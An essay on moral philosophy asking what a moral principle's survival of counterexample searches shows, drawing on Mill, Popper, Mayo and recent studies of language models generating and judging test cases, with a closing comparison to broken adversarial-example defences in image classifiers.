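# What it shows when a moral principle survives a strong search for counterexamples

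## Moral principles, counterexamples and what counts as survival

A moral principle is a general claim about right and wrong that its supporters mean to hold in every case it covers. Examples include "Lying is always wrong" and the utilitarian claim that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness. Philosophers have long tested such claims against examples. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes, and Socrates answers with a man who lends out a weapon, goes mad and then asks for it back. Returning the weapon would pay back what is owed but would not be just, so the suggestion fails. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, trace a method to this exchange: one person proposes a claim, another looks for a case where it fails, and the first tries to repair it.

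When a search finds a counterexample to a moral principle, the lesson is fairly clear, but it is much less clear what to conclude when a long and determined search finds none. The question is more pressing now that language models can write hundreds of thousands of test cases.

Counterexamples damage some principles more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" is like a standard, because it explains success on the stock market but hardly helps anyone choose shares, while "have a diversified portfolio" works as a guide. A guide can be good even if it occasionally misleads, but a standard that gives even one wrong answer is false as stated. Some principles are hedged, such as "other things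 equal, lying is wrong", and a defender can answer almost any counterexample to them by pointing to something that was not equal. Everyday principles tend to need some qualification. Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* gives the example of a rule against hurting others that allows people to hurt an attacker in self-defence. Some of the philosophers known as particularists deny that any exceptionless moral principles exist, so they would have to regard an unsuccessful search for counterexamples as one that stopped too early.

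Refuting an unhedged moral principle requires a case, which is a real or imagined situation the principle applies to, and a verdict, which is a judgment about that case. The verdict must be reached without appeal to the principle, because a judgment derived from the principle would always agree with it. If the verdict contradicts what the principle implies, at least one of the two is mistaken. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, in which one posits a hypothetical, deduces what a commitment implies about it, and treats an obviously absurd result as a sign of a flaw in the commitment. They add that the exercise draws out the consequences of people's intuitions but does not establish that the intuitions are true.

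Because of that caveat, we need to distinguish genuine counterexamples from accepted ones. A genuine counterexample is a case in which the principle gives the wrong answer. An accepted counterexample is a case that the judges say refutes the principle, whether or not they are right. The judges are the people or AI systems whose verdicts decide whether a counterexample is accepted, and the searcher is whoever looks for the cases. In the *Republic*, Socrates was the searcher, and Cephalus, who conceded the point, was in effect the judge of his own proposal.

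### The consent principle and the slavery contract

One appealing principle is that if every competent adult affected by an act has freely given informed consent to it, the act wrongs no one. It would explain why a surgeon may cut open a willing patient and why one boxer may hit another. The principle is meant only for acts that affect competent adults and nobody else. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in the chapter *Slavery* of *The Social Contract* (1762), wrote that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. A father who tried would wrong them, but children are not competent adults, so the case falls outside the principle's scope and is not a counterexample.

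A counterexample must therefore be an act that wrongs somebody even though everyone it affects is a competent, informed adult who consents to it. The best-known candidate is voluntary slavery, which John Stuart Mill discussed in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought society should leave people's voluntary acts alone unless they harm others, because a person's choice is evidence that he finds what he chooses desirable, or at least endurable. He made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery, because that man gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide what to do with his life. Mill argued that the principle of freedom cannot require that a man be "free not to be free".

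Mill asked whether anyone should enforce the contract, and he answered that it is void. He did not say who, if anyone, is wronged. A person could agree that courts should treat the contract as void and still think that signing it wronged nobody. A searcher has to add details to Mill's example to make it a test of the consent principle. Suppose a healthy, well-informed adult with no debts or dependants sells himself for life at a price he considers fair, and the contract says that no later change of mind will count. Ten years later he wants to leave, and the buyer holds him to the contract.

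The principle as worded requires only that the man *has given* consent, and he consented to exactly this treatment on the day he signed. A defender therefore can't set the case aside by replying that he no longer consents. If the judges then find that the buyer wrongs him, the slavery contract is an accepted counterexample and the search ends. Mill remarked that neither law nor opinion in most "civilised" countries would enforce such a contract, which is some reason to expect that verdict. Other judges have disagreed. According to Rousseau, who was arguing against him, the jurist Hugo Grotius took it for granted that an individual can make himself another man's slave.

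Rousseau's chapter also suggests a way for defenders of the consent principle to escape the counterexample. He wrote that a man who gives himself away for nothing is "out of his mind", and that this alone makes the act null. Rousseau meant this only of the free gift. He used other arguments against a man selling himself, since the seller at least gets his subsistence. One was that a master who has the right to demand everything of a slave can owe the slave nothing, so the agreement involves no real exchange and is void. But a defender of the consent principle can stretch the remark about the free gift to cover sales as well, by arguing that no competent adult would sign such a contract, so the man who signed was not competent and his case never fell under the principle.

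This reply has some merit, since signing away one's liberty could be a symptom of illness, and it would be reasonable to have a doctor look into it. But suppose the doctor examines everything except the contract and finds nothing wrong. If the defender still insists that the man is incompetent, "competent" has come to mean, in part, "unwilling to sign contracts like this one", and the principle can no longer fail on such cases, whatever the judges think of them. The defender has changed the principle by changing what one of its words means, and this is a repair, just as rewording the principle to escape the counterexample would be.

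### A case that divides the judges

In July 1991, Manuel Wackenheim, a French citizen with dwarfism, began appearing in discotheques, where he wore protective gear and customers threw him short distances onto an air bed. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned one of these events that October, and the mayor of Aix-en-Provence banned another in January 1992. Wackenheim challenged both bans in court.

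Wackenheim won at first, on different grounds in each town. The administrative court in Marseille held that the show did not affront human dignity. The one in Versailles held that even if it did, a mayor could not ban it without a particular local reason. In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (October 1995), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned both rulings. It accepted that Wackenheim took part freely and for pay, but held that using a disabled person as a projectile affronts human dignity by its very nature. Frydman (1995), in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, the independent opinion that the court heard before deciding, wrote that only each person's inner conviction could settle whether the show was degrading, which is close to a description of a verdict. He was convinced that the show plainly was degrading.

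Wackenheim took his complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee, where he argued that there was no work for dwarfs in France and that dignity consists in having a job. He lost there too, in *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002). The main issue was discrimination, since the ban applied only to people with dwarfism. The Committee found an objective reason for that, because only they could be thrown. It also accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public order, which it took to involve considerations of dignity.

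None of these bodies decided whether the customers wronged Wackenheim, which is what the consent principle is about. The claim that the show affronts human dignity does not settle that question by itself. One judge may think that a man whose dignity others affront is wronged whatever he agreed to, while another may think that the affront is to humanity at large, or to public decency, and that Wackenheim himself has no complaint. Frydman even wondered whether the show injured the spectators' dignity just as much.

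It is also uncertain whether the case falls under the principle, because judges can disagree about who is affected as well as about who is wronged. Frydman reported that a national association of people of short stature and the actress Mimie Mathy, who has dwarfism, had publicly protested. If the shows change how strangers treat everyone with dwarfism, then all of those people are affected, most of them never consented, and the principle implies nothing about the act.

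When judges disagree about a counterexample, whether the principle survives depends on a decision rule that someone must set beforehand. Drucker and Mahowald faced this problem with a definition of accusing as "to say someone did something wrong". The proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of five human raters accepted the counterexample, so the definition fails under majority rule but survives if rejecting it requires unanimity.

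### Three things people call survival

People say that a principle has survived in three quite different situations.

In one sense, a moral principle survives when nobody has proposed a counterexample to it. This may be because people searched for years and found none, or because nobody looked. We can learn something from the lack of proposed counterexamples only if we know how hard people searched and whether they would have reported any they found.

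In another, searchers have proposed cases and judges have rejected them. Later judges can reconsider the recorded cases, and what the rejections show depends heavily on who made them. Drucker and Mahowald had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, write counterexamples to definitions of everyday words such as "friend", "game" and "to consent". Drucker, Mahowald, three philosophy graduate students and the model itself then judged the same 60 counterexamples. The people accepted 32% on average and the model 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a human rater and the model, the person rejected what the model accepted. The same search can therefore easily leave a definition standing if the people judge the counterexamples but not if the model does. The human raters also often disagreed with each other, though less than they would have by chance.

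In the remaining situation, a counterexample succeeded and someone repaired the principle. For example, a defender might add "unless the act gives one person permanent control over another" to the consent principle. The exception covers Mill's slavery contract, but no one has yet searched for counterexamples to the new wording. The original wording failed, even though people may well say that the principle survived Mill's objection.

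A principle survives in the strict sense if a search ends with no accepted counterexample to it as first worded. This includes searches that turn up no cases and searches whose cases are all rejected, but not those that lead to the principle being repaired. The distinction matters in practice because repair can make a principle look very robust without making it better. Drucker and Mahowald let models from three companies attack and repair definitions for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, often by piling up exceptions, a pattern that critics of the method compare to overfitting in statistics. The share of counterexamples that Opus 4.5 judged valid fell from 48% to 9%, but its judgments showed no improvement in the definitions' accuracy after the first two rounds.

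### Cases written in bulk

Until recently, people searching for counterexamples had to think of each case themselves. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, automated much of this work with a system called OffTheRails. They began with a causal template, an outline of a story in which an agent can do something that brings about both a good and a harm. Three features of the story vary: whether the harm is a means to the good or a side effect of it, whether the harm depends on the agent or would happen anyway, and whether the agent acts or fails to stop someone else from acting. The language model GPT-4 supplied the people, places and consequences, and a program combined them into finished stories.

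In one scenario Noor, an architect, can renovate a city park, which means closing a place that residents love. Each scenario varies in three ways: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable, and whether the agent acts or fails to act. For example, the harm is avoidable if residents would keep their park when Noor did nothing, and unavoidable if the city has ordered construction anyway. In the version where Noor fails to act, a colleague renovates the park and Noor does not intervene. This gives eight versions of each scenario, so 50 scenarios made 400 test items. In the study, 100 participants rated only 80 of these items, drawn from ten scenarios, for whether the act was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. They were somewhat less permissive when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable. Whether the agent acted or failed to act had no clear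 effect. GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects apart within a single answer, so the researchers had to generate the two kinds of story separately and supervise that stage.

OffTheRails produces a fixed case set, meaning a list of cases written without any particular principle in mind. Such a list may contain no cases that test a given principle. The park story, for example, has no bearing on the consent principle because nobody in it asks the residents for consent. Someone searching for counterexamples to that principle would want cases that vary in competence, pressure and information.

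Newer generators are larger or draw on richer material. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of over 3,000 values and had three models write requests to an AI system in which the two values of a pair conflict. Adding variants that favour one side produced more than 410,000 scenarios, which they used to look for faults in the written principles that AI companies set for their models. Many of the faults were conflicts between two principles. Such a conflict shows that the two can't both be followed as written, but not which one is at fault. The three AI judges that checked compliance with OpenAI's principles agreed only about 70% of the time. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, built 307 dilemmas from film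 plots and AI-risk scenarios and added a compromise and a reframed option to each. People chose one of the added options about 60% of the time, which suggests that some verdicts on two-option dilemmas depend on which options the writer left out. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model extracts dilemmas from narrative text and encodes the competing duties as logical constraints for an automated solver.

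Several of these systems select for hard cases in a way that makes them poor at refuting moral principles. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a model writes dilemmas from combinations of four features, and a filter keeps only those on which three AI judges disagree enough. The prompt in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) names the moral principles that a dilemma should probe, but it includes an instruction to avoid an obviously correct answer. A convincing counterexample needs a nearly obvious answer, so these methods will tend to collect cases like Wackenheim's and discard cases like the slavery contract. A large number of cases also doesn't guarantee that the search has covered much of the range of relevant cases.

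The exchange between Socrates and Cephalus was an adaptive search, designed to test a particular claim and revised after each failure. The chains that Drucker and Mahowald ran are closer to it than any fixed list is. Suppose people or machines search this way for a long time and the consent principle, or a better one, survives as first worded. On one view, this corroborates the principle in Karl Popper's sense, because it has passed tests it could well have failed. On another, survival is mainly evidence about the searcher, whose limits could explain the empty result as well as the principle's truth could. On a third, verdicts on cases are too fallible for either survival or failure to settle much.

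## The view that survival corroborates a principle

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that scientists can never prove a general theory. However many white swans they have seen, the next one may be black. But they can propose theories and try hard to refute them, and Popper called a theory that passes such tests corroborated. Some philosophers have extended this to ethics, treating moral principles as the theories and verdicts on cases as the observations. If they are right, a principle that has survived a determined search for counterexamples has a standing that an untested principle lacks.

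### Bold claims and severe tests

We can restate any general claim as a prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the law of conservation of energy, which can be restated as the claim that there are no perpetual motion machines. The consent principle likewise rules out any case in which a consenting adult is wronged, whether in surgery, boxing, gambling, drug trials or slavery contracts, and a searcher can look for a counterexample in any of these. The claim that surgeons do not wrong patients who have agreed to an operation is much less exposed to counterexamples, because it covers only surgery.

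In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) preferred bolder claims, which rule out more. Such claims are less likely to be true, but they are more informative, and if they are false there are more ways to find out. He argued that science does not mainly aim at high probability, since a hypothesis can be probable just because it says very little.

A severe test is one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. Popper's favourite example was the test of Einstein's theory of relativity, which implied that light bends towards massive bodies. Physicists who relied on Newton had little reason to expect this, so there was a real risk that the theory would fail when Arthur Eddington checked it in 1919. A boxing match is a much weaker test of the consent principle, because people who accept the principle and people who reject it all expect judges to say that a boxer does not wrong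 his opponent by hitting him. The slavery contract is a far more severe test, because the principle's critics expect it to fail there. If most judges had thought carefully about the contract and found that the buyer does the seller no wrong, the critics would have had to explain that verdict.

The case for corroboration is strongest when a principle covers a great deal, and when able critics who want to refute it choose the cases and revise their attacks after each failure. The critics' hostility is useful. Popper thought that people should try to overthrow their own ideas but that few do, and that fortunately others will do it for them. If the critics still find no counterexample, the principle has passed a test that a false principle would probably have failed.

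Popper described corroboration as an "evaluating report of past performance", in a definition quoted in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration* (Sprenger, 2015). The report covers how testable a theory is, how severe its tests were and how it performed in them. It does not imply that the theory is probably true.

### Popper's measure of corroboration

In an appendix to his book, Popper tried to turn these ideas into a formula. He began by showing that evidence can support one claim and count against another, yet leave the second more probable. Suppose someone throws a die and tells us only that the number is even. This raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of any other result from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence supports "six" and counts against "not six", but "not six" is still twice as probable. A measure of support therefore can't simply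 be the probability of the claim given the evidence.

Popper instead compared how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is overall. If h is the claim, e is the evidence and P(e | h) is the probability of e given h, then

E = [P(e | h) − P(e)] / [P(e | h) + P(e)]

He called E the explanatory power of the claim. E also captures what makes a test severe. It is zero if the claim makes no difference to what we should expect, close to 1 if the claim led us to expect something that was otherwise very unlikely, and −1 if the claim ruled out what happened.

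For example, suppose the consent principle implies a verdict of "no wrong" and the judges make no mistakes. If we were already 95% sure of that verdict in the boxing case, E would be about 0.03. If we gave that verdict only a 10% chance in the slavery case and the judges returned it, E would be about 0.82. E would be zero for the stories about Noor and the park, which have no bearing on the principle.

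The degree of corroboration adjusts this figure:

C = E × [1 + P(h) × P(h | e)]

C is explanatory power, E, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2, which is larger for claims that are probable both before and after the test. The factor limits each claim's score to a maximum of 1 minus its probability before the test, so a bold claim can score nearly 1 and a claim that cannot be false scores 0. Popper held that a universal law has a probability of 0 in an infinite universe, and in that case C equals E.

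Popper calculated that, on some simple assumptions, a universal law that has passed n severe tests has a degree of corroboration, C, of n/(n + 2). That is 0.83 after ten tests and 0.98 after a hundred, although the law's probability stays at zero throughout. But favourable cases are easy to accumulate, and Popper insisted that C measures corroboration only if the evidence reports "the severest tests we have been able to design". A principle that agreed with the verdicts on as many scenarios as Zhang and colleagues generated would score above 0.99999, but that score would measure its corroboration only if the scenarios were such tests. Popper also admitted that no formula can fully capture what makes an attempt at refutation sincere and ingenious.

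The formula also has a flaw by Popper's own standards. Sprenger pointed out that if P(e | h) and P(e) stay fixed, C rises with the prior probability of the claim, although Popper wanted to reward improbable claims. Sprenger also proved that no measure of this general type can reward both successful prediction and boldness while meeting a few other reasonable conditions.

One of those conditions concerns padding. Adding "and the chicken came before the egg" to the wave theory of light makes the claim bolder, but experiments on light have not tested the addition, so they should not give the longer claim any extra credit. Moral principles can be padded just as easily. If we added "and breaking a promise to the dead wrongs them" to the consent principle, no search through cases of consent would have tested the new part. A bolder principle can deserve more credit for passing tests, but it does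 not deserve credit just for being bold.

Popper's formula does better if we hold the quality of the search fixed instead. A search's detection rate is the chance that it rejects a principle that has a genuine counterexample. Suppose a search has a detection rate of 90% and never rejects a principle that has no genuine counterexample. If we thought beforehand that the principle was almost certainly false, C is about 0.82 when it survives. If we thought it as likely to be true as false, its survival is less surprising and C is about 0.42.

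### Mayo's severity requirement

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo would call the test equally severe in both situations, because on her account severity depends on the testing procedure and not on what anyone believed beforehand. The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, which discusses Mayo's book of that title, gives her criterion roughly as follows: if the claim were false, the procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit with the claim than it did. As a formula,

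severity = P(a worse fit with h than e shows, if h is false)

A search for counterexamples either produces an accepted counterexample or does not. An accepted counterexample is the only result that fits the principle worse than survival does, so the severity of the search equals its detection rate, which is 90% in the example.

Mayo also draws a stronger conclusion from a severe test than Popper did. In *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* (2006), she accepts Popper's idea that data support a claim only if they come from a severe test, but argues that his followers, the critical rationalists, failed to justify it. Her own account suggests a justification. If a procedure would nearly always expose a certain kind of error, and it has exposed none, we have evidence that the error is absent.

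For a moral principle, that argument requires an estimate of how often searches of a given kind find counterexamples to false principles. To get one, someone would have to run such searches on principles already known to be false, including some that fail only in subtle ways, much as a chemist checks an instrument on samples of known composition. The estimate will also depend on how the principle is false. A search may be almost certain to expose a principle that fails in a tenth of all cases, but very unlikely to expose one that fails only in a rare combination of circumstances.

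### Verdicts as observations

Popper regarded criticism as the method of all rational discussion, in philosophy as much as in science, so ethics is a natural place to try his approach. *Critical rationalism and metaethics* (Engländer 2022) attributes such a proposal to the philosopher Ulrich Steinvorth. On this proposal, a moral theory consists of universal rules and aims that imply verdicts about particular cases. We compare these verdicts with our intuitions about the same cases, and if they conflict, we should, as a rule, treat the theory as falsified.

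Supporters of the proposal say "as a rule" because they accept that people's intuitions are unsystematic and sometimes contradict one another. They think we should occasionally keep the theory and give up the intuition, just as scientists sometimes reject an observation that conflicts with a good theory. The proposal is therefore less crude than the "naive falsificationism" that Timothy Williamson attacks, on which a single contrary verdict is enough to refute a theory.

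Popper thought that experience can prompt scientists to accept an observation report but can never prove it, so at some point they have to decide which reports to accept. He compared them to a jury, which settles a question of fact by agreement and can get it wrong, which is why there are rules for quashing verdicts. Accepting a counterexample in ethics is much the same, because it is also a decision that could be mistaken.

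The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare also compared moral argument to the testing of scientific hypotheses in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), but he did not use intuitions as the observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes one of his examples, in which A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B can consistently say "I will put A in prison." But if he says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle covering all creditors in his position, which implies that C ought to imprison B. B is unlikely to accept that, so he has to give up the principle.

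The principle fails here because B is unwilling to live with its consequences, whatever his intuitions about debt. One weakness of this test is that a "fanatic", as Hare called him, may hate debtors so much that he would go to prison himself, and then the principle survives. Hare later argued that such a person fails to give his own interests their due weight. But in the 1963 version, whether a principle survives depends on who is asked to accept it.

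### Why vague principles earn little

Popper complained that no conceivable human behaviour could contradict the theories of the psychoanalysts Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He wanted people to agree in advance on which observations would count as a refutation. A heavily hedged moral principle has the same weakness as those theories. "Other things equal, lying is wrong" gives us hardly any reason to expect one verdict over the other on a particular lie, so P(e | h) is about the same as P(e), E is close to zero, and the principle gains almost no corroboration however many cases it survives.

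The principle may still be true, and it may be a good guide. But surviving a search would corroborate it more if its supporters first listed everything that can excuse a lie, such as saving a life or keeping a surprise party secret. A searcher could then look for a permissible lie with none of those excuses.

The same reasoning helps separate good repairs from bad ones. *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (Frederick 2020) explains that Popper allowed scientists to revise a theory after a failed test only if the revision solves some problem besides the one that prompted it. Ideally, the revision should also yield new predictions that survive testing. Adding an exception for permanent control to the consent principle does not meet this standard, because it removes the slavery contract as a counterexample but implies nothing new about any other case.

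A bolder repair would be that an act wrongs a competent adult whenever he is not consenting to it at the time. This explains why the buyer wrongs the man who wants to leave after ten years. Unlike the original principle, it also implies that a boxer wrongs an opponent if he keeps hitting him after he has tried to quit. But it implies that surgeons wrong every patient under general anaesthetic too, since an unconscious patient is not consenting to anything. We learn from the repair's quick failure that earlier consent sometimes counts, whereas the cautious repair could have stood for years without our learning much from it.

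### An objection from Popper's own school

Engländer argues that the comparison between verdicts and observations fails. He is defending Hans Albert, the leading German critical rationalist, who held that moral norms rest on decisions rather than knowledge.

The argument starts from what makes an observation a test. A physicist's reading of a dial can count against a theory because the state of the apparatus affects the dial and the dial affects her eyes, so her report depends on the facts. The report can be wrong, but it is evidence of a fact separate from it, and that fact is what falsifies the theory. Moral intuitions could test a moral principle in the same way only if there were moral facts and those facts affected our intuitions. Engländer sees no sign that they do. No known law connects moral facts to the rest of nature, and nobody has a sense organ that responds to them.

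Engländer then considers several ways to avoid the problem. Moral facts might be invisible in the way electrons are, but scientists detect electrons through their effects, and moral facts seem to have none. The philosopher John McDowell compared values to colours, which are real even though they depend on how people perceive things. Engländer replies that we can trace the perception of colour from the surface, through the light, to the eye and the brain, but have no such account for the perception of value. A special moral sense would explain how we perceive value, but he finds no evidence for one and calls the idea mysterious.

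Engländer overstates the objection in saying that no regularities link the natural properties of things to people's perception of them as good or bad. Participants in the study by Fränken and colleagues were less permissive when a harm was avoidable or was a means to the good, and these are regularities of roughly that kind. They show that people respond to certain features of a case, but they don't show that those features make an act wrong, and Engländer's objection depends only on the second point.

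How much damage the objection does depends on what a verdict is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, so they have the most to lose. Some of them hold that these facts are natural facts. If wrongness consists in something like causing suffering or deceiving people, it can affect an observer as easily as anything else can. But these realists have to defend this identification, and much of their evidence for it consists of verdicts on cases. Other realists can point to mathematics, where a single counterexample refutes a conjecture even though numbers cause nothing. Engländer accepts that pure reasoning gives us knowledge of mathematics and logic, but he thinks it can establish only what follows from logic and the meanings of words, and he denies that substantive moral principles do. Realists therefore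 need some other explanation of why verdicts tend to be right. If they have one, survival corroborates the principle as a conjecture about what is really right and wrong, but otherwise even a very thorough search may have tested the principle only against shared opinion.

Defenders of **reflective equilibrium**, a method associated with John Rawls and developed by Norman Daniels, do not need any causal link. They adjust principles and considered judgments, roughly the ones people make calmly and with the relevant information, until the two fit together and with scientific findings about the world. Because they test a principle against the judgments themselves, survival shows that it coheres with the considered judgments of the people who tested it. Engländer correctly objects that coherence does not make any of those judgments true, but this does not affect a defender who claims only coherence.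 A more practical worry is that the method lets people drop a judgment to save a principle. If a defender of the consent principle talks himself out of his verdict on the slavery contract, his views are coherent, but his principle has passed no test. Survival means much here only if the judges record their verdicts before they know which ones would support the principle.

**Non-cognitivists**, such as Albert, think that verdicts express attitudes or decisions rather than report facts. They can agree with everything Engländer says and still find a use for counterexamples. A person who endorses a principle rarely foresees all its consequences, and a searcher can confront her with the ones she is least likely to accept, as in Hare's example of the creditor. If she still endorses the principle, survival shows that it remains acceptable to her once she knows more of what it commits her to. This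 result is not trivial, though it doesn't show that the principle is acceptable to people with different attitudes. Albert thought that people can criticise norms rationally even though norms are not a kind of knowledge.

Jürgen Habermas takes a position in between, holding that a norm is right if it would deserve acceptance under ideal conditions. A principle's survival among ordinary judges therefore counts in its favor only to the extent that those judges resemble ideal ones. Engländer replies that we would need a standard for what deserves acceptance, and that this standard would need its own justification.

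All of these views allow for corroboration as Popper defined it, because it is only a report of how a principle has done so far. They differ over whether success means agreement with moral facts, coherence with considered judgments, or continued acceptability. Engländer's objection therefore defeats the claim that survival must be a sign of truth, but not the weaker claim that a principle's survival of severe tests counts in its favor.

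### Relying on a principle that has survived

Even if survival is an achievement, it only shows how a principle did in past tests, while people want principles for cases they have not yet met. Critics have long made this complaint about Popper's philosophy of science. They object that if corroboration is no guide to a theory's future performance, it gives an engineer no reason to build a bridge using the best-corroborated theory. Elie Zahar, who was otherwise sympathetic to Popper, argued that technology cannot do without the notion of reliability.

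Popper answered that we should not rely on any theory, since none can be shown to be true, but that when we have to act we should prefer the one that has best survived criticism. He called this preference "risky but rational", because he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Few people found this satisfying. Frederick, who accepts the rest of Popper's theory of knowledge, argues that this part contradicts it. Requiring people to act on the best-tested theory makes sense only if we assume that it will keep succeeding, which is the kind of inductive assumption Popper rejected. Frederick holds instead that acting on the best-tested theory and acting against it are equally rational. By his account, Galileo built a telescope even though the best optical theory of the day implied that it could not work.

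That answer is consistent, but it is hard to accept for moral principles. If someone breaks a well-tested principle as an experiment and the principle turns out to be true, he has wronged somebody. Breaking it also doesn't show whether it was true, because he still has to judge whether what he did was wrong. People testing a moral principle have a better option than Galileo had, because they can use imaginary cases without breaking the principle.

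Hume's worry about induction was that what we have observed may be no guide to what we have not. In ethics, the complaint is that new cases may differ from the ones the searchers examined, for example because a new technology allows people to consent to things that nobody had imagined. Hardly anyone fears that familiar cases will change, such as slavery contracts becoming harmless. Mayo's account gives a partial answer. If a search would very probably have exposed the kind of failure that matters in the new case, finding no counterexample is a reason to rely on the principle there. But that reason is only as good as the estimate of how likely the search was to expose such a failure, and a searcher who has never thought of a kind of case has almost no chance of finding a counterexample in it.

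## The view that survival describes the searcher

A report that a search found no counterexample is first of all a report about the search. Its weight as evidence depends on who looked, how hard and where. People who hold the second view think we move too quickly from "nobody found one" to "there probably isn't one". They can agree with Popper and Mayo about what a severe test would show, but they object that few searches are severe and that the people running a search often can't tell whether theirs is.

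### Weak, narrow and correlated searchers

A weak searcher misses counterexamples through lack of skill or effort, and knowing a subject well does not guarantee skill at finding them. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave language models incorrect programs from programming competitions and asked for an input on which each program would fail. Human experts had already found one for every program. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the best reasoning models of early 2025, succeeded on fewer than 9% of the programs, although its ratings suggested that it could solve up to 48% of the problems from scratch. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a searcher who answers questions well may still be poor at exposing wrong answers.

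A narrow searcher may be very skilled but looks at only some kinds of case. Suppose a team of medical ethicists tests the consent principle on thousands of hospital cases. Patients can normally change their minds about treatment, so the team may never consider a person who has signed away the right to change their mind, however many hospital cases it tests.

Correlated searchers tend to miss the same counterexamples, so a hundred of them may find few that one would have missed. Choi and colleagues found a hint of this among language models. People wrote some of the extra options in their dilemmas, and the model GPT-5 wrote others. Human participants chose the extra options about equally often in both groups (60% and 62%). Fifteen language models chose them 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the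 comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that models from different companies have similar preferences. They may also miss the same counterexamples, but how often they do would have to be measured.

It can also be hard to tell a shared blind spot from a real fact about what is being tested. Drucker and Mahowald used Opus 4.5 to run six separate chains of attack and repair on each word's definition, and words that were hard to attack in one chain were usually hard in the others. Counterexamples succeeded 55% of the time for "neighbor" and 12% for "mistake". They conclude that some concepts really are harder to attack. That may be right, but the same model wrote the counterexamples, repaired the definitions and judged the results in all six chains, so its own blind spots could produce the same pattern.

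The success rate also fell within each chain, from 69% for the first counterexample to between 17% and 30% from the sixth onwards. Either the definitions had improved or the model was running out of ideas. Accuracy stalled early in the 50-round chains, which favours the second explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because Opus 4.5 rated accuracy on a five-point scale that may have been too coarse to register small gains.

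### Objections nobody has thought of

In *The Problem of Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi extends the worry about searchers into a general argument against trusting philosophical theories. Past philosophers typically failed to think of serious objections that others later raised. For example, Bertrand Russell defended his theory of names in 1905, decades before Saul Kripke raised what many now consider serious objections to it. Present philosophers are probably in the same position, so we should probably not believe their theories either. Mizrahi concludes that answering any number of objections to a claim gives it no support.

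He compares this to drawing balls from an urn that holds one red ball and a hundred blue ones. If we put back each blue ball we draw, the chance of drawing the red ball next never changes. Likewise, he argues, there is always another objection, so answering one does not make the theory more likely to be true.

The comparison assumes that the urn contains a red ball, but when we test a moral principle, we don't know whether it has any genuine counterexamples. If we don't know whether an urn contains red balls, a long run of blue ones is some evidence that it doesn't, even if we replace each ball. The strength of this evidence depends on how many red balls there would be if there were any, and on whether we are drawing from the whole urn or only from the top. Mizrahi's historical premise is also weaker than it looks. He lists eight theories that ran into trouble and says he could cite many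 more, but he does not count the theories that didn't run into trouble.

Nathan Ballantyne reaches a more modest conclusion. In a talk that Pigliucci (2012) reports in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?*, he pointed out that many able people never became philosophers because they chose other careers or died young. He argued that if they had examined our best arguments, they would very likely have given us reasons to abandon some of those arguments. One objection is that like-minded philosophers would have agreed with us, but Ballantyne doubts that sharing a method guarantees agreement. Applied to moral principles, his argument suggests that even a long search by every available expert involves only a small share of the able people who could have contributed.

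### Defences that had passed only their authors' tests

Philosophers can only guess how often their searches miss a counterexample. Machine learning researchers have better evidence, because they have often repeated one another's searches with stronger methods.

Much of this work concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough that an image-recognition program misidentifies them. In the 2010s many researchers proposed defences, tested them against the attacks they knew and reported that the defences worked. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten methods for spotting altered images. Two of these caught about 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about the detector. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at the detector as well, it succeeded every time,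 and the images needed only about 10% more alteration. Some methods that gave a little protection on digits gave none on colour photographs, so testing on digits alone was also too narrow.

The following year Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference. The standard attack works out which small change to an image would push the program furthest towards an error, makes that change and repeats. Seven of the defences made this calculation useless, sometimes unintentionally, but the adversarial examples were still there. With other methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The inventors of one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". A similar attack cut the program's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

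A vague moral principle can frustrate a search in a similar way. If its defenders can always stretch the meaning of "competent", the searcher never learns which change to a case would bring it closer to a counterexample.

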